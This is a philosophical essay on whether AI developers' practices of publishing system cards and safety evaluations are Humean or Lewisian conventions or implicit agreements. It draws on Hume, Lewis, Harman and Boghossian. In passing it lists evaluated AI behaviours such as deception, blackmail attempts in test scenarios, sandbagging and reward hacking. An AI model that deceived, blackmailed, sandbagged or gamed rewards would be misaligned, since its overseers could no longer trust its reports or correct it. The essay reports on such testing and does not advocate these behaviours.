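# Can disclosure and evaluation norms among competing AI developers arise as conventions without explicit agreement?

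## What is being asked, and what counts as a convention?

Frontier developers, the companies that train and release the most capable AI models, compete for customers, staff and money, yet most of them publish a good deal about the dangers of their own products. They usually release a major model with a report on the tests they ran and the safeguards they added, and several also let outsiders examine the model. For years no contract or law required this. Philosophers and game theorists use the word "convention" for a practice that each party keeps up because it expects the others to keep it up. Disclosure and evaluation among AI developers might be a convention in that sense, with no agreement behind it, or might only resemble one.

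In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with a system card (some developers say "model card"), a document that reports a model's evaluations and safeguards. It was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as Willison noted in the blog post *System Card* (2025). No customer's contract required the card. In its own *System Card* (2025), Anthropic attributes the most serious tests to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it imposed on itself. The policy requires the company to test frontier models before release for their ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to hack, and to work autonomously.

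Anthropic outlined the training data and explained how it decided to release the models. It ran tens of thousands of test prompts per model to see how each handled plainly harmful requests, and Opus 4 gave a harmless answer 98.43% of the time. An "alignment assessment" covered deception, attempts at blackmail in test scenarios, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Other chapters covered reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating the scoring), the model's possible welfare, results on weapons, hacking and autonomy, and third-party assessments. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the level of weapons-related ability at which its policy requires stronger protections, so it applied them as a precaution. Competitors could use much of this information to win customers from Anthropic.

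### The practices

That one document brings together four practices: publishing the card, testing for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety framework, and giving outside evaluators access. The first two are separate because a firm could run the tests and tell nobody. A safety framework, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy, states in advance which abilities would call for which safeguards. As for outside evaluators, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cited testing by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, as consistent with the company's own view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Anthropic released the next version two months later, on November 9, with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its system card again had sections on METR's findings and on tests by the British government's AI Security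 Institute, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A published framework still leaves the company a lot of discretion. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the November model had not crossed the higher threshold for biological risk, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what test result would have counted as crossing it.

Rivals report on similar topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), hallucinations, health questions and whether the models deceive their users. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists assessments of biological threats, cyber threats and AI self-improvement for OpenAI's larger November release. These categories are similar to Anthropic's.

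The cards are less alike in their details. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards with their supporting pages, about 476,000 words, and tried to compare them. They found that developers often test different things, and that two firms reporting the same benchmark may have run different versions of it or used different settings. Some cards are mostly about capability, others mostly about safety. One developer also started late, with Grok 4.6 the first Grok model to have an extensive card.

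### Five explanations for one practice

Suppose that every frontier developer did publish a system card with every major model. At least five different stories would fit that observation.

- The firms made an explicit agreement. They stated a commitment to one another, in a contract or a joint pledge.
- They reached an implicit agreement, an understanding that nobody stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) traces the idea to John Locke and defines it negatively: nobody agreed explicitly, but matters stand as if they had. The hard part is to explain in which respects they stand that way.
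- They follow a convention. Each publishes because it expects the others to, and they could have settled on some other practice instead.
- The law requires it, and the firms are avoiding penalties.
- Each firm has an independent interest in publishing. Its customers ask for safety evidence, say, or its own engineers want the results written up, and it would go on publishing if it were the only developer in the world.

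This list leaves out a single firm's published policy because no other developer has committed to anything in return. When Anthropic commits to running certain tests, for example, its commitment is to the public or to itself.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask what a firm would do if all its rivals stopped publishing. A firm that publishes out of independent interest would continue, and one that publishes because the law requires it would continue as long as the penalties were credible. A firm following a convention would probably stop, because it would no longer have a reason to publish. A firm that is party to an agreement may also stop, but it would have a complaint, because the others would have broken their word or, if the agreement was implicit, an understanding that was supposed to be equally binding. That complaint is the main thing an implicit agreement adds to a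 convention, and it is hard to see from outside.

Real cases will be mixtures. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, which accompanied a modest upgrade to Opus 4, explains that the company's policy did not require new tests for dangerous abilities. The policy requires them when a model is notably more capable on automated tests in the risky areas (four times or more in "effective compute") or when six months' worth of improvements has accumulated, and neither had happened. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, to track the model's progress and to check its own safety assumptions. A firm with no rivals would have the same reasons to test. So firms may test largely out of independent interest even if that isn't why they publish the results, and evidence about one of the four practices can't be assumed to apply to the others.

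Law has also begun to make conventions harder to identify. In the Fable 5.1 card and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, Anthropic tied its tests to a "Frontier Compliance Framework" as well as to its scaling policy. The name suggests that the company now has external requirements to meet. The 2025 release is therefore the clearer case.

### Hume's rowers

The oldest careful account of convention is Hume's, in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). David Hume wanted to know how people came to respect one another's property before there was any government to make them. He answered that they do it by convention, which he describes as "a general sense of common interest". I notice that it suits me to leave your goods alone, provided you leave mine alone; you notice the same; each of us makes this plain to the other, and we both act accordingly. No promise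 passes between us. (Hume thought none could at this stage, since promising itself rests on convention.)

Hume's example is two men in a boat who pull the oars together "tho' they have never given promises to each other". Neither man gains by rowing alone. Each pulls because he supposes the other will, and he can see at every stroke whether he was right. Hume says the actions of each "have a reference to those of the other", unlike the actions of two strangers who both put up umbrellas because it is raining.

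Hume also thought the rule about property "arises gradually", gaining force as people repeatedly found out how inconvenient it was to break it, so on his account a convention needs no founding moment. He saw that a single act of compliance can be a loss to whoever performs it. One act of honesty towards a miser or a bigot may do nobody any good. Such acts are beneficial only as part of a whole system, and a person has a motive to take part only if they suppose that others will do the same. A developer that publishes embarrassing test results while its competitors publish nothing faces the same problem.

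Hume calls the rowers' arrangement "a convention or agreement". But he uses "agreement" broadly, for any coordination of this sort, so his wording should not settle whether an implicit agreement is the same thing as a convention.

### Lewis's definition

The American philosopher David Lewis took up Hume's idea two centuries later and gave it a precise form. Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, starts from coordination problems: situations where people share an interest in matching their actions and there is more than one way to do it. Two friends want to have dinner together and don't mind which of two restaurants they go to, so long as they both turn up at the same one. A convention, for Lewis, is a solution to a problem like this that comes up again and again. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the definition, a regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring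 situation is a convention when five conditions hold:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of what people might do.
4. If all but one conform, everyone would rather that the last one conformed as well.
5. Some rival regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time, would have served: had all but one been following that one, everyone would have wanted the last to follow it too.

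Lewis adds that these conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

For system cards, the population is the frontier developers, and the recurring situation is the release of a major model. The regularity that might count as a convention is that the developer publishes a card with the model.

Conformity is decent but incomplete. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions, which matters because the Grok models went a long time without an extensive card. But one company that stays out for years is a much larger share of a field of a few large companies than one driver is of a population of millions. The degree of conformity also depends on how finely one describes the regularity. Developers widely conform to "publish something substantial about safety" but, going by what Campsie and colleagues found,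 conform very little to "run these tests under these settings and report them in this form."

Lewis's account requires developers to expect one another to conform. This is harder to establish than conformity itself, because a card shows what its publisher did, not what it thought its rivals would do. Outsiders expect the cards. Mowshowitz reviews each one as it appears and now skips the parts that match the previous edition. Developers probably expect them too, but the reason Anthropic gave in the Opus 4 card was its own policy, with no mention of what other developers were doing.

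Lewis's requirement of similar preferences fits disclosure worst. The two friends going to dinner want the same thing, but each of two developers might most prefer that the other disclose while it does not. Lewis's account allows some conflict. If a phone call drops, each caller would rather the other called back and paid, but both prefer paying to not talking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as an impure coordination problem. The conflict over disclosure stays within what Lewis allows as long as each firm would rather publish than be the only one that doesn't.

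Among rivals, the condition about the last conformer has two parts. If every other developer publishes, a firm must want the one remaining rival to publish too, and it generally will, since it can then read what that rival discloses. The firm must also prefer to publish when it is itself the last holdout. Whether it does depends on how much it would lose by staying silent while everyone else is open, which can't be settled by definition.

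Instead of publishing a system card with each model, developers might all have given their test results in confidence to a government institute and published only a short notice, or issued one company-wide risk report a year. (Anthropic issues risk reports alongside its cards, so a risk report is an alternative only where it replaces them.) Either seems workable, and if so, publishing a card per model is at least partly arbitrary in the way Lewis requires. His condition excludes things people would do regardless, such as eating and sleeping. It is awkward to apply to system cards, because the details, such as format, timing and choice of tests, are the most arbitrary part of the practice but also the part on which developers agree least. They share the broad habit of reporting on safety, but that is the part most likely to have independent reasons behind it.

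Publication is a good way to create common knowledge of developers' conduct, because each developer can read the others' cards and knows that the others can read its own. If three firms ran identical biology tests and told no one, they would share a regularity, but none of them could rely on it. Publication is less useful for creating common knowledge of preferences, because a public card reveals little about whether the firm would rather have kept quiet.

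Critics have disputed nearly every part of Lewis's definition. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore object to the requirement of common knowledge. Tyler Burge accepts that a convention must have an alternative but denies that the participants must know of one. An isolated people might believe theirs is the only possible language and would still be speaking it by convention. Others treat conventionality as a matter of degree. A looser definition keeps what Hume and Lewis have in common, that a convention is a regularity people keep because they expect others to keep it, where another regularity could have served. This is a fairer test for competing companies, because their preferences alone would make them fail Lewis's full definition.

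A norm is a rule that the members of a group accept and think they may rightly criticise anyone for breaking. A convention needs only matching expectations, and philosophers dispute whether it is always accompanied by a norm.

### Two games the developers might be playing

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, where no party gains by changing its choice alone. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. Conventions in Lewis's sense are only one kind of equilibrium. If publishing were the best policy for each firm whatever the others did, all of them publishing would be stable, but it would not be a convention, because each firm would be acting on independent interest.

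In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, and both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. Disclosure would be a dilemma of this kind if publishing a card took staff time and embarrassed the publisher, while the benefit, such as public trust in AI companies generally, went to every firm whether or not it had published. Each firm would then prefer to leave disclosure to the others. If the game is played only once, disclosure can't be a convention, because it isn't an equilibrium. Robert Sugden argues that when the same parties meet repeatedly, a habit of answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection can become a convention of reciprocity. Lewis would not count this as a convention, because his definition requires a coordination problem.

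Cooperation is easier in the assurance game, which goes back to Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, though any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The stag is worth more to everyone, but a hunter who waits for it alone goes hungry. Each hunter therefore has reason to stay if he expects the others to stay, and reason to leave if he doubts them. Disclosure would be an assurance game if a firm gained from publishing when its rivals also published, because readers could then compare results and no firm's bad results would stand out, but lost from publishing alone. All publishing and none publishing would then both be equilibria, and which one occurred would depend on what each firm expected the others to do.

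Hume's rowers are playing something close to an assurance game. Pomona College's course notes, *Hume on Conventions* (2023), contrast his view with that of Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes thought that people without a government would attack first for fear of being attacked, and that only a state could get them out of this situation. The notes present it as a prisoner's dilemma. Hume thought the situation was different, and that keeping to rules of property was about as obvious as rowing.

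The assurance game is a problem for Lewis's requirement that a convention have an alternative that could also have been a convention. Seumas Miller points out that a hunter who goes after hares doesn't care whether the others do the same, so hare-hunting can't be a convention on Lewis's definition. That leaves stag-hunting, which Miller thinks clearly could be a convention, without the alternative Lewis requires. The same would be true of disclosure if the only other option were silence and silent firms didn't care whether others disclosed. It therefore matters that firms could have disclosed in other ways, such as by reporting confidentially to a government institute.

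No one can tell from the cards which game the developers are in, and it may differ from one practice to another. Whichever game it is, three questions are open. The first is whether such a practice can start among firms that have agreed to nothing. The second is whether it then binds them, so that a firm that drops it has wronged somebody and not just changed its policy. The third is whether it lasts, since a practice could start without agreement, and even bind for a time, but end when new firms enter the field or the people who began it leave.

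## Does implicit agreement presuppose the norms it is meant to explain?

When several AI developers publish their evaluations without a contract, a natural explanation is that they have an implicit agreement, an understanding that none of them ever stated. Critics raise an old objection, called the presupposition objection. They argue that such an understanding can bind a firm only if the firm already accepts some norm that the agreement didn't create, such as a norm of sticking to one's understandings. Philosophers have raised versions of this objection against theories of government, language, logic and morality. This section starts with morality because the philosopher who based it on implicit agreement also answered the objection at length.

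### Harman's theory of morality

Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher, published the theory in a 1975 essay that later appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman, 2015). He held that morality arises when a group of people reach an implicit agreement about how to treat one another. In his sense, people agree when each of them intends to follow some plan or set of principles on the understanding that the others intend to follow it too. They don't have to say anything, and because habits count as intentions, they can be party to the agreement without having thought about it.

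People reach implicit agreement by adjusting to one another and by a kind of silent bargaining. Each forms a conditional intention to behave in a certain way if the others do. Their intentions differ because their interests do, and they make concessions until they reach a compromise. Disclosure norms could in principle arise this way. One developer publishes its test results in the hope that its rivals will follow, a rival publishes rather less, and over several releases they converge on a level of disclosure that all of them can accept.

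Harman concluded that moral judgments are relative to agreements. He thought "it was wrong of him to do that" is relative in much the way that "the dog is large" is. A dog may be large compared with chihuahuas but not compared with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply large. He limited the claim to what he called inner judgments, which concern what a particular person ought to do or was wrong to do. He analysed the "ought" in them as a four-place relation, Ought(A, D, C, M), which means roughly that, given agent A's motivating attitudes M and considerations C, D is the action that A has the best reasons to take. Normally, M is an intention to keep to an agreement that the speaker, the agent and the audience share.

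Harman's best-known example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. His current assignment is to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. We can call him a criminal and send the police after him. But Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, because that would imply that our moral reasons carry some weight with him, which they don't.

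As evidence for the bargaining, Harman pointed out that most people think a doctor must not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, even though doctors have a duty to help as many patients as they can. A bargain would explain why the duty not to harm is so much stronger than the duty to help, which would be hard to explain if morality came from sympathy. Rich and poor, strong and weak, all gain from a rule against harming one another. Under a strong rule of mutual aid, the rich and strong would do most of the helping and get little back, so they would hold out for a weaker one. Harman offered this explanation as a hypothesis.

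Loren Lomasky's 1979 reply, *Harman's Moral Relativism*, attacks both supports of the theory. Lomasky points out that the gangster would understand somebody who told him that he ought to kill Ortcutt and should get it over with, and would probably agree. If that sentence makes sense, its denial should too. Lomasky compares the gangster with a car that has run somebody over. Blaming the car is senseless because cars can't respond to reasons of any kind. Telling the gangster not to kill is only pointless, because he won't listen, and the same judgment might well help someone else, such as an earnest Kantian who hates murder but worries that the gangster has promised to commit one.

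Lomasky also doubts that bargaining explains why we think the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. Rich people who bargained purely out of self-interest would reject even a weak duty of charity, yet most of us think there is one. He cites Christopher New's objection that someone strong but poor has little reason to accept a rule against harm, since he has little to fear from the weak and could take property from those of them who are rich. Lomasky prefers an explanation from natural rights, in the tradition of John Locke. On this view, each person has their own life to lead, and harming them interferes with that. A strong duty of mutual aid would interfere too, because everyone would always have to be available to help with other people's projects.

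The point about charity is weaker than it looks, because Harman's bargainers are not helpless when they are poor. In one of his examples, slaves can organise and threaten revolt, which gives their owners a reason to come to a new understanding. But Lomasky is right that the oddity has other possible explanations, so it can't establish that anybody bargained. Similarly, if AI developers publish freely where disclosure would barely harm their interests and say less where it would harm them a lot, they could have reached a silent bargain or each decided separately.

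### Why keep an agreement?

One form of the presupposition objection concerns the duty to keep agreements:

1. An implicit agreement explains why people must follow a rule only if the agreement binds them.
2. An agreement binds people only if they already have a duty to keep their agreements.
3. That duty can't come from the agreement in question, and if it came from an earlier agreement, the same problem would arise again.
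4. So at least one duty does not come from agreement.

David Hume used an argument of this kind against the theory that governments owe their authority to the consent of their subjects. In *Of the Original Contract*, he imagines asking a defender of that theory why we must obey the government. The defender answers that we have tacitly promised to, and that people should keep their word. Hume then asks why they should, and the only good answer he can find is that trade and cooperation would be impossible if they didn't. But society would also be impossible without government, so the same sort of reason supports obedience directly, and "we gain nothing by resolving the one into the other". Strictly speaking, this shows that the tacit promise is redundant, not that the theory is circular.

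Hume also denied that most people had given tacit consent. He argued that staying in a country counts as consent only if people think they have a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day has not chosen his country, just as a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep has not chosen its captain if his only alternative is to jump into the sea. AI developers have more choice. The long wait for an extensive Grok card illustrates that a company could release models without one and stay in business, so publishing one might express some sort of consent.

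In the *Treatise*, in the section *Of the obligation of promises*, Hume went further and argued that promises themselves depend on convention. He tried to identify the mental act involved in promising. It can't be resolving to do something, because a resolution alone binds nobody, or wanting to do it, because we can promise things we dread. It can't be willing the action either, because the will affects only what we do now and a promise concerns the future. That leaves willing the obligation itself, but on Hume's theory an obligation depends on feelings of approval and disapproval, which nobody can produce by deciding to. Pomona College's *Hume on Promises* (2023) illustrates the puzzle with a promise to meet for lunch, where one short sentence seems to change what is morally required.

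Hume's solution starts with two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but whoever helps first has no assurance that the other will return the favour, so neither helps and both lose their harvest. People eventually learn from such experiences to use a special form of words, "I promise", and to stop trusting anyone who says it and then fails to perform. Anyone who makes a promise then has a selfish reason to keep it, and Hume calls this interest the "first obligation" to keep promises. Education, the efforts of politicians and concern for the public interest later add a moral feeling.

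Hume can accept that a duty to keep agreements must exist before agreements can bind. He avoids a regress because he thinks a convention produced that duty without any promise. According to Pomona College's notes, Hume's farmers, unlike the rowers in his boat, must act at different times. Developers are more like the farmers because they release models weeks or months apart, so the firm that publishes first must wait to see what the others do.

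Philosophers disagree about whether promises need a convention. Cohon's *Hume on Promises and the Peculiar Act of the Mind* (2006) lists John Rawls and Elizabeth Anscombe as agreeing with Hume that they do, and names T. M. Scanlon as the most famous living opponent at the time. If Scanlon is right, the duty to keep agreements exists before any convention does. That would count against a theory that derives all duties from convention, but it would help developers, who could rely on the duty without having to create it.

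Theorists who want agreement to be the ultimate foundation of norms are in a worse position. Kliemt (2015), in *Anthony de Jasay and the Political Economy of the State*, sets out the views of Jasay, an Anglo-Hungarian economist who rejected social contract theory. Basing the institution of contract on a contract would require either an endless series of earlier contracts or a circle. If the theorist replies that we know some obligations before any contract, then what is right ultimately depends on that knowledge, not on consent. Jasay accepted that promising can be a convention, but noticed that it doesn't enforce itself as the rule of the road does, because a person may profit from breaking a promise, while a driver who breaks the rule endangers himself. Promising therefore needs "satellite" conventions for dealing with people who break their word. Kliemt doubts that self-interest alone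 will sustain these conventions, because punishing a promise-breaker is a chore each person would rather leave to others.

For Harman, to agree is to intend to do one's part as long as others do theirs, and a person who intends to do something already has a motive to do it. He thought the objection came from picturing agreement as a ritual, like a handshake, after which one can always ask why anybody should do what they agreed to. He thought people who ask when we all agreed, and how we signalled it, are also picturing a ritual. An agreement in intentions has no particular starting moment and exists for as long as people have the intentions.

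This reply explains why people act on the agreement, but it is much less convincing about why they are bound by it. A developer might intend to publish if its rivals do, then change its mind while they are still publishing. On Harman's definition, it has simply left the agreement. Under his theory of inner judgments, the others can't easily say it was wrong to leave, because that judgment would depend on an intention it no longer shares. They could still criticise it for breaking another moral rule it accepts, such as one against misleading people. But they have a rather weak basis for the complaint that distinguishes an implicit agreement from a mere convention. Margaret Gilbert proposes a stronger tie, joint commitment, which a party can't dissolve alone.

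### Do the parties need moral concepts first?

Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva raised a different difficulty in their book *Relativism*. Harman had compared moralities with versions of football, since whether something deserves a penalty depends on which version people are playing. Baghramian and Coliva reply that people can invent football without already having football concepts, but can't invent morality without already having moral ones.

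1. To establish a moral norm by agreement, people must negotiate about it or at least decide to adopt it.
2. They can do this only if they already understand concepts such as "good" and "evil" and know how to apply them.
3. People who know how to apply those concepts already make some value judgments.
4. So some value judgments come before any agreement, and moral values are not purely a product of agreement.

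Similar problems are well known in accounts of language and logic. Bertrand Russell thought it absurd that language could have begun by agreement, since elders who had never spoken would have had to meet and decide what to call a cow. W. V. Quine made a similar point about logic in 1936. If logical truths hold because we have adopted conventions about which inferences are valid, those conventions must be general, such as "all inferences of this form are valid", because there are infinitely many valid inferences and nobody could have approved them one at a time. But to apply a general convention to a particular inference, we have to reason that this inference is valid because it has the stated form, and that reasoning already uses the logic that the convention was supposed to create.

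Paul Boghossian, a critic of relativism, defends Harman on this point in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention* (2022). Boghossian first argues that people can set up a moral norm without having moral concepts. They would need such concepts if they had to debate propositions such as "slavery is wrong", but a group can also establish a norm through behaviour. Its members punish those who do a certain thing, teach children not to do it, and encourage anger or resentment towards anyone who does. Boghossian argues that it must be possible in general to establish norms through behaviour, because language is conventional and its first conventions can't have been set up in words.

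He then argues that the conclusion does not follow even if people do need moral concepts before they can bargain. Evolution might have given them those concepts, and even some moral beliefs. Harman himself later suggested that all humans might share a core morality, a little like the universal grammar that some linguists posit beneath particular languages. Such universal beliefs would not show that there are objective moral values, since beliefs can be universal and still false. Boghossian concedes that a defender of the theory would then have to say that each moral norm is either conventional or innate, rather than that all are conventional.

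Boghossian thinks even that concession is unnecessary because, in his view, moral concepts have very little built into them. A person can understand "wrong" by knowing that it is used to criticise, blame and discourage, without holding any view about which actions are wrong. He takes this lesson from G. E. Moore's open question argument. Someone who understands "wrong" can still wonder whether torture for amusement is wrong, whereas someone who wondered whether a quadrilateral has four sides would not understand "quadrilateral". People could therefore enter the negotiation with the concept of wrongness without having already judged any action wrong. Boghossian remarks that the concept of football is more restricted, since a game in which players mostly use their hands wouldn't be football.

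The two steps are not equally secure. Punishing somebody for an act means treating the act as deserving a hostile response, not just hurting them afterwards, and a critic could say that this already involves a rudimentary idea of wrongness. If so, the wordless route also needs the claim that moral concepts are nearly empty. With that claim added, the reply seems good enough. Baghramian and Coliva would still have shown that a group needs some capacity for normative thought before it can agree on norms, but not which norms it will adopt.

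### Agreements made under force

A third version of the objection starts from coercion:

1. An agreement that one party forces on another does not bind the victim.
2. The principle that forced agreements don't bind is a moral principle, and we use it to decide which agreements count.
3. A principle that decides which agreements count can't get its authority from one of them.
4. So at least one moral principle comes before agreement.

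Harman again distinguishes the ritual from the intention. The principle about force applies to promises, signatures and other rituals, and he thinks people accept it as part of their underlying agreement in intentions. He can also explain how people can criticise that agreement from inside. In a society where everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery, perhaps because of a myth that slaves are subhuman, other accepted principles might still imply that nobody should own slaves. If so, the owners ought to free them by the society's own standards, and exposing the myth would reveal the conflict.

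Harman acknowledges that this reply has an unwelcome consequence. He describes a second slave-owning society in which nothing in the shared understanding counts against slavery. He thinks such a society is unlikely, because it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether they were born slave or free, and people feel some pressure to make their attitudes coherent. But inertia and self-interest might outweigh that pressure. If they did, we could call the society unjust and its slavery evil, but Harman thinks we couldn't appropriately say that it was morally wrong of the owners to keep slaves. Anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable has a reason to think that some principle comes before agreement.

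Hume drew the opposite lesson from the same fact about coercion. A badly wounded man who promises a surgeon money for a cure has to pay, while a man who promises money to a robber does not. Yet both act from fear, and Hume thought force was not essentially different from other motives of hope and fear. He argued that the difference between the cases would be hard to explain if promises bound people by nature, but easy if promising is a human invention for the public good, because the public benefits when surgeons get paid but not when robbers do. On this view, the exception for force arose with the institution of promising, or developed around it, and needs no earlier moral principle.

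### Doing without agreement

Lewis's account of convention avoids all three versions of the objection, because it needs only matching expectations and leaves agreement out. Nobody needs a duty to keep agreements, since nobody has made one. Nobody needs moral concepts in order to drive on the side where they expect to meet no oncoming traffic. And the question of which forced agreements count doesn't arise. Russell's speechless elders are no obstacle either. People could have come to use a sound for cows because others had used it before and they expected them to do so again, with no meeting at any stage. (Whether people can recognise what counts as "the same again" without some earlier shared understanding is a further difficulty, but it is a difficulty about salience and not about agreement.)

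However, Lewis's theory explains less than Harman wanted, which was to use agreement to make sense of "ought". It can account for a regularity and the expectations that support it, but it doesn't by itself give anybody a duty to conform.

The economist Robert Sugden thinks there is good reason to call conventions implicit agreements, even if they need no agreement. *Can a Humean be a Contractarian?* (Sugden 2009) argues that a follower of Hume can also be a contractarian in the sense of the economist James Buchanan, who thought that governments should carry out voluntary exchanges between individuals rather than try to maximise a single measure of social welfare. Hume's conventions emerge spontaneously, without a contract, but they benefit everybody who takes part, and Sugden thinks this makes them closely related to agreements.

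Jasay disagreed, warning in *Ordered Anarchy and Contractarianism* (2010) that if people accepted Sugden's view, political thought would become "even more woolly than it is already". Kliemt's essay shows why this mattered to Jasay. For Jasay, people have no duties to one another until conventions arise, and conventions deserve respect because they grow out of the choices of free individuals. In his view, some people always impose the state on others, and the language of contract makes submission look like consent. In *Contractarianism as a Broad Church* (2013), Sugden answered that Hume did regard a convention as an implicit agreement. On his reading, an exchange of promises is a special case of convention. He also read Hume as a conservative who justified existing governments as conventions, not as an anarchist.

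Chwaszcza (2013) concluded that nobody can be both a contractarian and a Humean, because Hume traced obligations to the consequences of having certain rules rather than to a hypothetical contract. An introduction to the debate, *Can the Social Contract Be Signed by an Invisible Hand?*, observed that a more contested normative issue lies behind the apparent quarrel over what makes conventions work and what Hume meant. Edmundson (2025), in *Hume's Critique*, described how later theorists have combined convention with hypothetical contract. On this approach, a government is legitimate if people have a convention of conforming to a social contract that clear-minded individuals would hypothetically approve. The convention shows that people follow the arrangement, and the hypothetical contract is supposed to show that they have reason to.

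Part of this dispute is over a word that Hume himself used loosely. But Kliemt points out a problem for Sugden. Once everyone in a region drives on the left, a person born there is no freer to agree or disagree with the rule than if the state had enacted it. The rule benefits them even though they never agreed to it, so mutual advantage is not enough for consent. Similarly, every AI developer might gain from a practice of publishing evaluations without any of them having promised the others to follow it. A firm that then stopped publishing would harm its rivals without breaking a promise.

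### What developers can take for granted

None of these philosophers was writing about AI companies, so the application to developers is analysis and goes beyond anything they claimed.

The presupposition objection is most damaging to theories that try to derive all of morality or all of language from agreement, because they have nothing else to draw on. A theory of disclosure among AI developers has to explain only one norm, for instance that a developer should publish a system card with each major model. The explanation is circular if it relies on that norm, or on something that exists only because of it. If it relies on other norms, it may be incomplete, but it isn't circular. For example, an explanation of why chess players shake hands after a game can assume general norms of politeness.

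Developers can rely on norms and concepts that are distinct from N and don't depend on it. Their staff learned as children that people should keep to their understandings, so the duty to keep agreements predates system cards, whether it comes from convention, as Hume thought, or from something deeper. They also have the concepts they would need for bargaining. An executive who thinks it unfair that her company publishes its failures while a rival hides its own is using an idea of fairness she already had. Many of the researchers come from academic science, where people routinely write up their methods and results.

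Coercion is less of a problem than it first appears. Suppose a small developer publishes its evaluations only because a large customer has threatened to leave. On Harman's definition, the firm isn't a party to the agreement, because it intends to publish for as long as the customer insists, not on the understanding that its rivals will publish too. The case belongs with independent interest, and classifying it that way requires no prior principle about coercion.

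Critics could also object that if developers have an implicit agreement, it should be possible to say what it requires, and nobody can state exactly which tests a system card must contain. Harman answered the same objection about morality by comparing moral agreement with the understanding among the players in an orchestra or the members of an acrobatic team, who can often recognise a breach without being able to state the rule. The comparison works for serious breaches, such as releasing a major model with no safety information. It works less well for details, because an orchestra rehearses together and corrects mistakes at once, while rival companies mostly see one another's finished documents.

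### Can anyone trust the first report?

Truthfulness is a harder case because the explanation relies on a norm that looks very much like the one it is meant to explain.

1. A firm gains from publishing an evaluation only if readers give it some credence.
2. Readers give it credence only if they expect developers to report truthfully.
3. The expectation that developers report truthfully is part of the norm of disclosure.
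4. So the norm of disclosure can get started only if part of it already exists.

Lewis addressed a similar problem in *Languages and Language* (1975). He argued that a language belongs to a particular population because its members have a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. Speakers try to say only what is true in it, and listeners tend to believe what they hear. Each side has a reason to do its part if the other does, and their common interest in communication sustains the convention.

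This helps in one respect, since the trust in the second premise can be a prediction rather than a belief about what developers ought to do. If a firm's earlier reports held up, readers will trust the next one more, which gives the firm more reason to report accurately again. Truthfulness and trust support each other, but this isn't circular, because trust in each report rests on earlier reports.

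But Lewis's convention of truthfulness is narrower than its name suggests. He considered the objection that truthfulness can't be conventional because it has no real alternative. If everyone said the opposite of what they meant and everyone knew it, they would be speaking truthfully in a different language. He replied that the convention is truthfulness in a particular language, and the alternatives are truthfulness in other languages. So the convention settles what sentences mean, which communication requires, but it doesn't explain why a speaker who would gain from lying should tell the truth. A company that fakes a safety score relies on the convention as much as an honest one does, because the fake score deceives readers only if they take it to mean what such scores usually mean.

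We can't rely on the common interest in communication here either. Two people arranging to meet both want the listener to have accurate beliefs, but a developer would like readers to believe that its model is safe whether or not it is. Developers need some other motive for honesty. Hume described one, the threat of never being trusted again, but it requires that someone can catch the lie. Employees might leak the real results, or outside evaluators might run the tests themselves. Laws against fraud add a penalty, and many people simply dislike lying. These checks and motives don't depend on a norm of publishing system cards. The third premise is therefore false as it stands, because the expectation of basic honesty comes mostly from outside the practice of disclosure. That outside source, not Lewis's convention, removes the circularity.

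Lewis's convention also presupposes a shared language, which developers and their readers only partly have for evaluations. They share English but much less of the vocabulary of benchmarks. Campsie and colleagues found that two firms can report results under the same benchmark name without having run the same test. Each firm's number can then be true by its own conventions and still mislead anyone who compares them. Greater honesty can't solve this problem, because competitors need common definitions. They have to develop those somehow, whether by copying one another or by adopting an outsider's standard.

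Omission is harder still, because every sentence in a system card could be true even if the firm left out its three worst results. General honesty gives some protection, since most people think deliberate half-truths are deceptive, but it doesn't determine which tests a developer must report. That depends on what readers have come to expect. If they expect every card to cover biological weapons, a card without that section will look suspicious, which gives the firm a reason to include one. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the firm got a bad result, never ran the test or lacked space. A rule of completeness therefore depends largely on readers expecting completeness, and that expectation is itself part of the disclosure norm.

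The rule could still start small, because some statements are informative before readers have any expectations about what a card should cover. For example, readers had some reason to believe Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 4 might have reached its weapons threshold, because a company that only wanted to reassure people would have left it out. This evidence is imperfect, since a warning that a model may be dangerously capable also advertises its capability. If several firms publish informative cards, even incomplete ones, and include similar sections, readers will start to look for those sections. Only then will a firm that leaves one out be expected to explain the omission.

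## Does a convention oblige a firm to keep it?

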